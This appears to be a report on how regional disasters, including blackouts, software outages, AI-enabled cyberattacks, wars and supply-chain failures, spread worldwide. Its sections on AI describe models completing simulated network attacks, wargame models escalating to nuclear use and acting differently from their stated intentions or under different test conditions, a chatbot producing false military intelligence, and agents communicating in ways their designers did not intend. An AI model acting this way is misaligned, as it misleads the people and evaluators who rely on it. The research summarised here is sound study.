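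| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the Iberian system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, puts the total loss by 12:33:18 at 2.5 GW, all of it in Spain. Automatic defences in both countries then cut off customers to restore the frequency. Cutting off customers is the right remedy for a power shortage, but it leaves lines even more lightly loaded, and it couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

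The Iberian blackout briefly affected a small area of France near the border. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. The lines to France disconnected automatically three seconds before the final collapse, too soon for anyone to have decided to cut them.

The same lines helped to end the blackout. A power station needs electricity to start its pumps and controls, and only some stations can start without an outside supply (a "black start"). A line from France was live again at 12:44, about 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04 (ENTSO-E, 2025). Several Spanish hydroelectric plants made black starts in the same hour, and the restored areas grew until they met. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that 99.95% of demand was back by 7:00 the next morning.

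Portugal's only neighbour, Spain, was also blacked out, so Portugal had to restart its grid without outside power. Its two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, and the first line from Spain came back at 18:36. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22, before Spain at around 04:00, presumably because it is much smaller. If France and Morocco had also been blacked out, Spain would have depended on its own black starts, and Portugal's first attempts suggest that these can't be relied on. Blackouts therefore last longer when neighbouring grids fail together than when they fail one at a time.

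### CrowdStrike and the cloud

CrowdStrike, an American company, makes security software that runs deep inside Windows and can inspect everything a computer does. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack. The file used 21 pieces of information, but part of the program supplied only 20. Computers that loaded the file tried to read memory they shouldn't have, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

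Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The failure disrupted airline check-in desks, hospitals, broadcasters, and the records software of many family doctors in England. The American airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. China was almost entirely unaffected because few organisations there bought CrowdStrike's product. The failure's reach depended on who used the software, not on distance.

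CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that were switched off during that time were unaffected. The others couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff usually had to visit each machine and delete the file. At 15 minutes a machine, that is about two million hours of work. Tens of thousands of organisations worked at the same time, and CrowdStrike reported about 99% of its Windows software back online by 29 July.

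Cloud companies rent out computers and storage, and they try to prevent worldwide failures by dividing their systems into separate regions. On 20 October 2025, two automated programs in Amazon's largest cloud region, in northern Virginia, tried to update the same internet address record for a widely used database. The slower program overwrote the new record with an old one, which the other program then deleted because it was out of date. This left no address, so other software couldn't connect to the database, although it was still working.

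Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours, but full recovery took about 15. During the outage, the system that starts rented computers lost contact with many of its physical machines, and the rush to reconnect overwhelmed it. Amazon's other regions kept running, but a British bank and the United Kingdom's tax authority still had service problems, because organisations abroad also rent computers in Virginia or use Amazon functions based there. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received reports from more than 60 countries.

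Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up about a fifth of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to classify visitors to a site as people or programs, and every few minutes it sends a new file for that model to its whole network. A database change doubled the file's size, pushing it past a built-in limit and crashing the software that handled web traffic in many countries. Most traffic flowed normally again about three hours later. The model made no error, but a file that existed only to supply it had taken down services that didn't otherwise need the model.

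In each of these three cases, nothing had physically broken, one company knew what it had changed, and a correct version still existed. An attacker who gained control of the same update system would try to remove those advantages, for example by wiping disks and backups, as NotPetya did. Such an attack through a product as widely used as CrowdStrike's could disrupt hospitals and airlines on most continents for weeks or months.

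### Could AI turn separate grids into one target?

Cyberattacks have so far caused only small blackouts. In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened the breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Attacking each additional grid would have required more months of skilled work. AI could reduce that work, which would weaken one of the main reasons attacks on infrastructure have stayed local.

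AISI measures this kind of skill with simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first getting in to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16 and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a seven-step attack on simulated industrial controls in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

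These ranges are easier than real targets. They have no active defenders and few tools for detecting and blocking intruders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Their designers include weaknesses that make the attack possible, whereas a real network may have none that an attacker can link together. Even after taking over a utility's office network, an attacker may still be far from controlling its power stations, because many utilities separate the two.

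As with self-replication, repeated attempts can make up for a modest success rate. Suppose an attacker must break into ten grids separately, with a 30% chance of success per attempt. With one attempt on each, the chance that all ten fall is about 6 in a million. With ten attempts on each, it is about 75%. But if real defences cut the chance to 1% per attempt and defenders shut out the intruder after ten tries, the chance of taking all ten falls below one in a billion. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances in the 30% case, because a grid without the right weakness will resist every attempt. It suggests that quick detection protects more against AI attacks than against a human team that can make only a few tries.

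Breaking into power systems does not necessarily cause a lasting blackout. On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged the devices that connect them to the grid operator. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating power. In Spain, the official investigation into the April 2025 blackout found vulnerabilities and poor configuration in several digital systems but no evidence of a cyberattack, according to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*.

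### One supplier, many operators

An attacker who controls software that many grids share could attack them all at once. Solar panels are the clearest current example. Each installation has an inverter, which turns its output into current the grid can use, and manufacturers can often update inverters over the internet. A 2025 study by the engineering firm DNV for the industry association SolarPower Europe found that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled over 3 GW of capacity. Continental Europe keeps enough reserve to survive a sudden loss of about 3 GW. A single faulty or malicious update could therefore cut off more power than the reserve can replace, and the same manufacturer's inverters might also be in Brazil and Australia.

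AI control software could also cause failures in separate power grids without an attack. If one company sells a model that decides when batteries charge and power stations run, operators in separate synchronous areas may all install the same flaw. Grid operators mostly use AI to make forecasts and advise staff, so a person usually reviews its output before it affects the grid. That protection weakens as operators let AI make decisions that have to be made in seconds.

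*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents trade and manage power on a smart grid. Among the dangers it identifies are agents developing ways of communicating that their designers didn't intend, and herding, where many agents react to the same signal in the same way. For example, if a million home batteries each started charging at 5 kW when the price dropped, they would add 5 GW of demand almost at once. The study doesn't measure how likely such scenarios are, but something like herding has happened in Spain without AI. ENTSO-E found that some plants there changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching a piece of the grid on or off.

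A supplier can contain many faults by updating 1% of customers first and waiting. If CrowdStrike had done this with its faulty file, perhaps 85,000 machines would have crashed. Waiting works less well against a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as high voltage on a sunny spring day with low demand, because every customer may have the update by then. Customers who share a supplier can therefore all fail from the same fault, which is the kind of failure the beta-factor model describes. Operators can avoid much of this danger by keeping staff who can run a grid by hand or by using a different supplier for their backup, but they pay for these precautions every year and may never need them.

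### Hours and months

Most of the harm from losing a service comes after the first day, so the number of people who lose it is a poor guide to how badly they are affected. Backup batteries and generators keep hospitals, water pumps and telephone masts running for some hours. People begin to die in larger numbers when fuel deliveries stop, medicines spoil and dialysis clinics stay closed.

Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. Kishore and colleagues surveyed households there and found that they went without electricity for an average of 84 days up to the end of the year. The last customers waited about 11 months. For the 3.3 million people affected, an average of 84 days comes to about 6.7 billion person-hours without power. The Iberian blackout cut off about 17 times as many people, but if they waited 10 hours on average, the total was about 0.55 billion.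 The official estimate of deaths after the hurricane is 2,975, though many had causes other than the loss of power.

Software failures can also affect a small area for a long time. In June 2024, criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, full recovery took months, and one hospital trust later found that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

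| Event | Who lost service | Time to recover | What slowed the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | 50 million people in two countries | Up to 4 days, with some cuts for longer | Restarting power stations |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers worldwide | Hours to about 10 days | Visiting each machine |
| Iberia, 2025 | Over 55 million people in two countries | About 16 hours | Black starts and reconnection |
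| Amazon, 2025 | Users in more than 60 countries | About 15 hours | A backlog after the fault was fixed |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Patients in part of London | Months | Rebuilding damaged systems |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million people | Up to 11 months | Replacing destroyed equipment |

Outages that were both widespread and long would require physical damage in many places. Software alone can cause physical damage. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, wrecked a diesel generator in a test by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid. But protective devices exist to prevent this, so an attacker would have to defeat them at each site, and nobody is known to have done so across a whole grid. ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* lists AI as a factor that could make powerful cyberattacks on infrastructure easier. ALLFED,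 a charity that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, does not estimate how much easier.

The large transformers that connect power stations to long-distance lines would matter most. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build them to order, and buyers commonly wait two to four years. If an attack ruined ten of them in one country, neighbours might lend spares and other buyers might give up their places in the queue. If the world's factories could make 20 extra transformers a month, replacing 100 would take five months, but replacing 1,000 would take more than four years. Grids with no line between them still depend on the same few factories, so damage to many grids at once would prolong the blackout in each country.

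## Would an AI-enabled war stay where it started?

AI could help start a war by misinforming a government, and it could shape the fighting by choosing targets or steering weapons. Most wars stay in one part of the world. A war reaches other countries when more states join, when the fighting escalates to far more destructive weapons, or when physical effects such as smoke travel to places that took no part. Wars also raise prices and interrupt supplies abroad, as other disasters do.

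In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people within a few years, across several regions. They judge that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on that scale soon, because of their cost and the limited number states could build. They think AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons is much more dangerous.

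### Which wars draw in other states

Civil wars cluster in certain parts of the world. This could be because neighbouring countries often share poverty and weak governments, or because the wars themselves spread. Halvard Buhaug and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch tested both explanations in a 2008 study. After they accounted for each country's own characteristics, a conflict next door still raised the risk of a new one. The risk did not clearly rise with greater exposure to nearby fighting, but it was higher in countries with ethnic ties to the groups fighting next door. The wars that spread were mainly separatist ones.

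Spread of this kind usually stays within a region. The Second Congo War, which began in 1998, drew in the armies of Rwanda, Uganda, Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia, among others. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated 5.4 million excess deaths by 2007, mostly from disease and hunger, though other researchers think that figure is much too high. Even if the higher figure is right, the catastrophe was regional, because nearly all the dead were in one country.

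Alliances can spread a war much further. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France, Belgium and Britain were at war too. But great powers can fight each other without the war spreading. American and Chinese troops killed one another in large numbers in Korea between 1950 and 1953, yet neither government attacked the other's homeland.

Aaron Clauset studied the sizes of 95 wars between states, fought between 1823 and 2003, in a 2018 paper. For roughly the larger half of them, the chance that a war kills at least x soldiers is close to

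P(at least x) = (x / 7,061)^−0.53

Under this formula, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. About 7% of wars that kill at least 7,061 soldiers kill at least a million, and about 2% kill at least ten million. The Second World War, with more than 16 million battle deaths, fits this pattern. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change.

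Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård disagree. In 2020 they analysed the same kind of data with a method that uses small wars as well as large ones, and found that wars had probably become less deadly from about 1950. Data on only 95 wars is too little to settle the matter. The formula is also based on soldiers' deaths, not the number of countries involved, so it doesn't show how many wars spread beyond their region, although the two deadliest were fought on several continents.

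None of this evidence involves AI. If kinship and alliances decide who joins a war, AI may change little. Many people worry that remote and autonomous weapons would let a government join a distant war without risking its own soldiers, since that risk is one of the main reasons to stay out. But cheap drones also help small states resist large ones, which might discourage outsiders from stepping in.

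### How AI could speed up or slow down escalation

AI is more likely to affect escalation, because escalation depends on what leaders believe and how long they have to decide. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

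When attacks are rare, even a good warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000, and a real attack happens once a century. Officials would see about 37 false alarms for each real one. If AI cut the false alarms tenfold, there would still be nearly four for each real attack, so any given alarm would probably be false. Officials could also become less careful because the improved system is usually right about other things. If they used to act on one false alarm in 50 but now act on one in five, the number of mistaken responses stays the same.

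Speed has the same double effect. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and less than ten between India and Pakistan. If AI analysed the warning data in one minute instead of the five that staff needed, leaders would have four more minutes to think or call the other side. They would lose that benefit if they feared the enemy's AI had also become faster and felt they had to act first.

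Better judgement is another argument for using AI in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, list the usual claims that AI can process more information, decide faster and make less emotional decisions. It isn't obvious that less emotion would help. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, points out that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and a model has no such fear.

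Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). But that commitment does not rule out using AI to prepare the reports that inform those decisions.

### The Chinese ship

In October 2026, headlines claimed that AI had nearly caused a war between the United States and China. One of them, NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), credits CNN and adds no evidence of its own. CNN's original story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), reported on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that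 a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, BOL News' summary of CNN's account, cites four sources who described U.S. preparations to intercept a Chinese ship. Two of them said aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then checked the underlying intelligence, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

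An analyst had asked the chatbot about the ship's manifest, and it had combined public information with intercepted communications. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian summary of the CNN story, calls this the kind of document military officials trust. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, since it made an unchecked guess look verified. One source told CNN that this was not an isolated error.

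No official has confirmed the story, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to CNN. The incident probably happened roughly as described, since CNN had several sources, but they were anonymous, and "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Similar incidents that didn't involve AI have ended without war. In 1993 the United States wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and the dispute ended with an inspection in a Saudi port. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and in 2001 a Chinese pilot died when his fighter collided with an American spy plane.

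The story does show how an error could repeat. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 that orders the department to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. BOL News reports that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single framework for independently checking what these tools produce. One careful official can stop one false report, but that check is harder if thousands of analysts produce reports faster than anyone can verify them.

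### Simulated crises between language models

Researchers can't run real nuclear crises, so they have simulated them with language models. Rivera and colleagues published an early example in 2024. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran every combination of five models and three starting situations ten times, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

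All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant fall in escalation later, even in the neutral scenario, where no one had attacked anyone beforehand. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, but a version without safety training chose them in about 7% of its actions. These models are now long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

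In Payne's 2026 study, three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each of the 21 games, both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In some turns, an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent wasn't told.

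At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 to it from a slightly lower level of escalation. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

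GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of them. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought it very restrained.

The scoring in these games explains part of the result. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. The models didn't see numerical rankings of the options, but a losing side had little to gain from a concession and could sometimes win by a last-minute nuclear strike. A real leader who won that way would be left with a country where many people had died. The rules can't explain everything, because models behaved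 differently under the same rules. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of another scenario without using a nuclear weapon.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. Each model answered each version of a scenario five times by choosing from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The answers also depended on which real country the model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

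Five runs of the same escalation question all gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases some runs chose a nuclear option while others did not. A government might be advised to threaten nuclear war, then get the opposite advice if it repeated the same request.

GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 studies, so the gap between their results partly reflects differences between the tests. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but in under 2% of its answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn would add up to about 28% over 16 turns. Longer play therefore explains some of the difference, and the competitive rules and deadlines probably explain much of the rest.

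Games like these can show that a model is capable of recommending escalation and that small changes in the setting alter its advice, but not how often a real government would follow that advice. They are also weak evidence that AI would be worse than people, because most have no human players for comparison. An exception is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

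The results also suggest that if two rival governments relied on the same few models in a real crisis, their AI advisers might misread the situation in the same way at the same time. Whether this made war more likely would depend on the model, as it did in the games between identical copies.

### What smoke from a regional nuclear war could do

A nuclear war between neighbours could kill people on every continent even if no other state joined. Radioactive fallout would do most of its harm within a few hundred kilometres of the explosions, but the global danger comes from fire. Bombs dropped on cities would start huge fires in buildings, fuel and plastic, which give off black soot that absorbs sunlight.

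Rain washes out soot near the ground within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, above the clouds. Sunlight heats the soot there, the warm air carries it higher, and winds spread it around the world. Some of it would stay for years. The soot would block some sunlight, making the surface colder and drier. Frost would shorten the growing season, and harvests would fail in countries far from the war. Researchers call this "nuclear winter".

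A local event can cool much of the world, as the volcano Tambora did when it erupted in Indonesia in April 1815 and sent particles into the stratosphere. The following year, harvests failed in parts of Europe and North America. The particles were mostly sulphates, which reflect sunlight and fall out faster than soot would.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated how five versions of a war between India and Pakistan would affect the food supply. They combined a climate model with models of maize, rice, soybeans, wheat and fisheries. The table shows their estimates of how many people would have no food by the end of the second year.

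| Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |

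Xia and colleagues modeled nuclear wars of different sizes between India and Pakistan. In the smallest war, calories from the world's main crops fall by about 7% on average over five years, which is more than any drop since global records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by up to half. India and Pakistan together had about 1.4 billion people in 2010, the population year used in the study, so if 2.5 billion people had no food, more than a billion of them would be in other countries.

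The estimates assume that international food trade stops and that people eat some of the grain now fed to animals. If exporters kept selling, fewer people would starve in countries that import food. The widely quoted figure of more than two billion deaths also depends on large arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India and Pakistan had about 350 warheads between them in early 2025, and most are probably much smaller than 100 kilotons. The first two rows are closer to what the two countries could do now.

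AI could change how likely such a war is and how many weapons the two sides fire before somebody stops, but it would not change this physics. The two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire, so fighting between them doesn't inevitably escalate. But with so little warning time, each has a strong reason to automate its warning systems.

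### The dispute over soot

The estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is the main point of disagreement. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and that a lasting nuclear winter was unlikely. Robock and other climate scientists replied that the simulated area had too little to burn, unlike the dense cities of South Asia, and that the simulation stopped too soon to follow the whole fire. Reisner's group defended its result.

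Past fires partly support each side. Retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells alight in 1991, and some scientists expected the smoke to damage harvests across Asia. The smoke mostly stayed in the lower atmosphere, and its effects were regional. But in August 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia reached a height of about 12 km, and sunlight then heated its soot, lifting the smoke to about 23 km within two months. Sunlight can therefore lift smoke this way, although the 2017 smoke contained only a few thousand tonnes of soot, compared with 5 million in the smallest scenario.

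How far the harm would spread depends heavily on how much soot rises. If only a third of the expected soot rose from a war with 250 small bombs, the effects would be close to those of the 100-bomb war, and about 255 million people would be short of food instead of 926 million. If only a hundredth rose, the climate would barely change and the war would be a regional catastrophe, with tens of millions of deaths in South Asia.

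A 2025 report from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, traced the possible effects of nuclear war from explosions through fires, smoke, climate, crops and societies. The report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, found large uncertainties, including how much material would burn and how high the soot would rise, and called for coordinated comparisons between models. A global famine after a regional nuclear war therefore remains a serious possibility, but nobody can state its probability with confidence.

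A neutral country could not keep the soot out by closing its borders or cutting its cables. The most effective protection is for leaders to avoid war, fire fewer weapons or spare cities. Once the smoke had risen, governments could only limit the hunger, by using stored grain, planting crops that tolerate cold and sharing food with countries whose harvests had failed.

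## How do broken supply chains carry a regional disaster abroad?

A war, blackout or epidemic can stop a factory on another continent if that factory depends on supplies from the disaster area. In March 2011 an earthquake closed a chemical plant at Onahama, on Japan's north-east coast. The plant was the only place where the German company Merck KGaA made a pigment that gives car paint its sparkle. Within weeks Ford and Chrysler restricted orders for cars in some shades of black and red.

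Car buyers who couldn't get the colour they wanted could choose white, but fertiliser or diesel would have been harder to replace. AI caused none of the disruptions for which good data exist, but earthquakes and wars are useful evidence about AI disasters because a missing part affects its buyer in the same way whatever stopped the supply.

### Stocks, substitutes and the number of producers

Suppose a supplier stops for D days, another supplier would need L days to start delivering, and the factory has S days of stock. The factory then stands idle for about

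min(D, L) − S

days, or not at all if the result is below zero. With an outage of 90 days, a replacement after 30 and stock for 10, it loses 20 days. If it had kept stock for 30 days, it would have lost none.

The time L depends largely on how many other places make the same thing. If ten equal producers share a market and one stops, the other nine have to make about 11% more, which they may manage with overtime. If there are only two, the other has to double its output. If the place that stops made 90% of the world's supply, everyone else has to make ten times as much, which means building new factories.

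Stockpiles of parts can keep a factory running for a while after a supplier fails, but they don't replace the supplier. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota asked its suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of computer chips, and it kept its lines running in early 2021 while other carmakers cut production for lack of chips. By that September, Toyota was also cutting its planned output by about 40%.

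### Japan in 2011

Japan's 2011 earthquake is the best natural experiment on this question because it was sudden, nobody caused it, and it struck a small part of a large economy. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. Based on their size alone, that drop should have lowered national growth by about 0.1 percentage points.

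Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records from a credit-reporting agency to trace which firms traded with each other, and compared them by how many steps separated them from the disaster area. Sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with a supplier there and by 3.1 points at firms with a customer there. Two steps away, it fell by 2.8 points at customers of the affected firms' customers and by 2.1 points at suppliers of their suppliers. In their model, the disaster cut Japan's growth that year by 0.47 points. Without any trade between firms inside and outside the area, the figure would have been 0.21, so links between firms account for more than half of the damage.

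The damage from a disaster also depends on the region's place in the supply network. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that an earthquake in the Tokai region, a manufacturing centre, has more than a one-in-ten chance of reducing Japan's growth by up to 2.17 percentage points over the next 30 years.

The 2011 earthquake in Japan also reduced output in the United States. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, matched American customs and census records to firms' owners. Imports from Japan fell by about 20 percentage points in April 2011, once all the shipments sent before the earthquake had arrived. At the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, output fell immediately, and by almost exactly as much as imports.

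The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can swap one input for another. At zero, a firm can't substitute at all, so losing a tenth of one input cuts output by a tenth. Boehm and colleagues estimate 0.2 for materials at the Japanese subsidiaries and between 0.42 and 0.62 at other firms that used Japanese inputs, both lower than economists usually assume. These estimates apply to a disruption of a few months. Over several years, firms can redesign products and find new suppliers.

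American manufacturing output dipped by about one percentage point, and Japanese production and exports had recovered by July. Nearly 20,000 people died in Japan, while missing parts only lowered output abroad for a few months.

### Every firm in Ecuador

Studies of a single disaster show which links mattered in that disaster. To find out which failures would matter most, *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) uses tax records of sales between registered companies in Ecuador. Its network for 2015 has 86,385 firms and about 3.4 million links from buyers to suppliers, and leaves out people who trade as individuals.

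Researchers switched off firms in a computer model and followed the losses to suppliers and customers. Suppliers lose sales in proportion to what the failed firm used to buy. Customers lose production, depending on whether the missing input is essential and how easily they can replace it. The model measures how hard a failed supplier is to replace by dividing its sales by the sales left in its industry. For example, if a factory buys all of an essential input from a supplier with 10% of the market and only that supplier fails, the factory loses 10/90, or about 11%, of its output. If a rival with 80% of the market fails too, only 10% of the market is left, so the ratio is 10/10 and the factory stops completely.

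In the model, 64 firms could each bring down more than 80% of national production by failing alone. The loss is nearly the same whichever one fails, so these firms form what Fialkowski and colleagues call a plateau when firms are ranked by the loss they would cause. Many would cause such large losses because they depend on one another, so losing any of them brings down much the same set of firms.

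Some pairs of firms would cause severe losses only if both failed at once. The most extreme pair would reduce output by 94% if both firms failed together, but by less than 0.4% if they failed at different times. Such pairs are extremely rare. A search found about 30 that would cut production by more than 80%, out of nearly 4 billion possible pairs, and a random sample of two million contained none.

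No economy is known to have lost nine-tenths of its output because one company closed. The model exaggerates because it leaves out inventories, price rises that would send scarce goods to the firms that need them most, and new contracts with other suppliers. It also covers only domestic supply links, so it can't show an Ecuadorian firm replacing a local supplier with a Peruvian one, or failing because a Chinese supplier did. Fialkowski and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound.

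A national network can't show how much of the world economy a regional disaster would bring down, but the reasoning about replaceability applies to countries as well as firms. The world can do without a country that makes 10% of a product unless the country that makes 80% has also stopped making it. Regional disasters are more likely than scattered failures to stop both, because industries cluster and one event can close most of the competitors at once.

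### Advanced chips

Production of advanced computer chips is more concentrated than that of any other major product. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design, took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Estimates usually put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips, the kind used in phones and AI data centres, at around 90%. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel can make some too, but they couldn't come close to replacing Taiwan's output quickly. A new plant takes years to build and needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

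Even a modest chip shortage is expensive. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers built 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than planned and lost $210 billion in sales, mostly because they lacked cheap, older chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of a year's output, and that a blockade without fighting would cost 5%. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, the worst year of the pandemic. The war estimate includes lost trade with China and falling markets as well as missing chips. Both Taiwan estimates are informed guesses, since no war or blockade has ever cut off the island's chips.

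A shortage of new chips would leave more time to respond than a shortage of food, because people wouldn't starve, at least at first. Phones, tractors and hospital scanners already in use would keep working, and the losses would build up over months as machines broke and nobody could replace them.

The world economy may depend more on Taiwan than it did in 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) quotes Silvana Tenreyro, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as saying that AI accounted for almost half of the growth in world trade between 2023 and 2025. Much of that trade is in servers built around Taiwanese chips. The AI boom has helped the world economy absorb a war in the Persian Gulf in 2026, so losing the boom during such a war would be far worse than either shock alone.

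### Oil and fertiliser from the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The strait had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, warned of a major energy crisis in *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* (2026). Fortune's *IMF slashes global growth forecast blaming war in the Middle East* (2026) reports a severe scenario in which world growth would fall to 2%.

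The war lasted much longer than the IMF had assumed in its April scenario, but the world economy did better than the scenario projected. In October, the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, compared with 3.5% in 2025. According to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF calculated that the closure would have cut growth by 0.9 points if nobody had adapted, and that the actual loss was about 0.3 points. Gulf producers rerouted oil, other countries pumped more, and governments and companies drew down their stockpiles.

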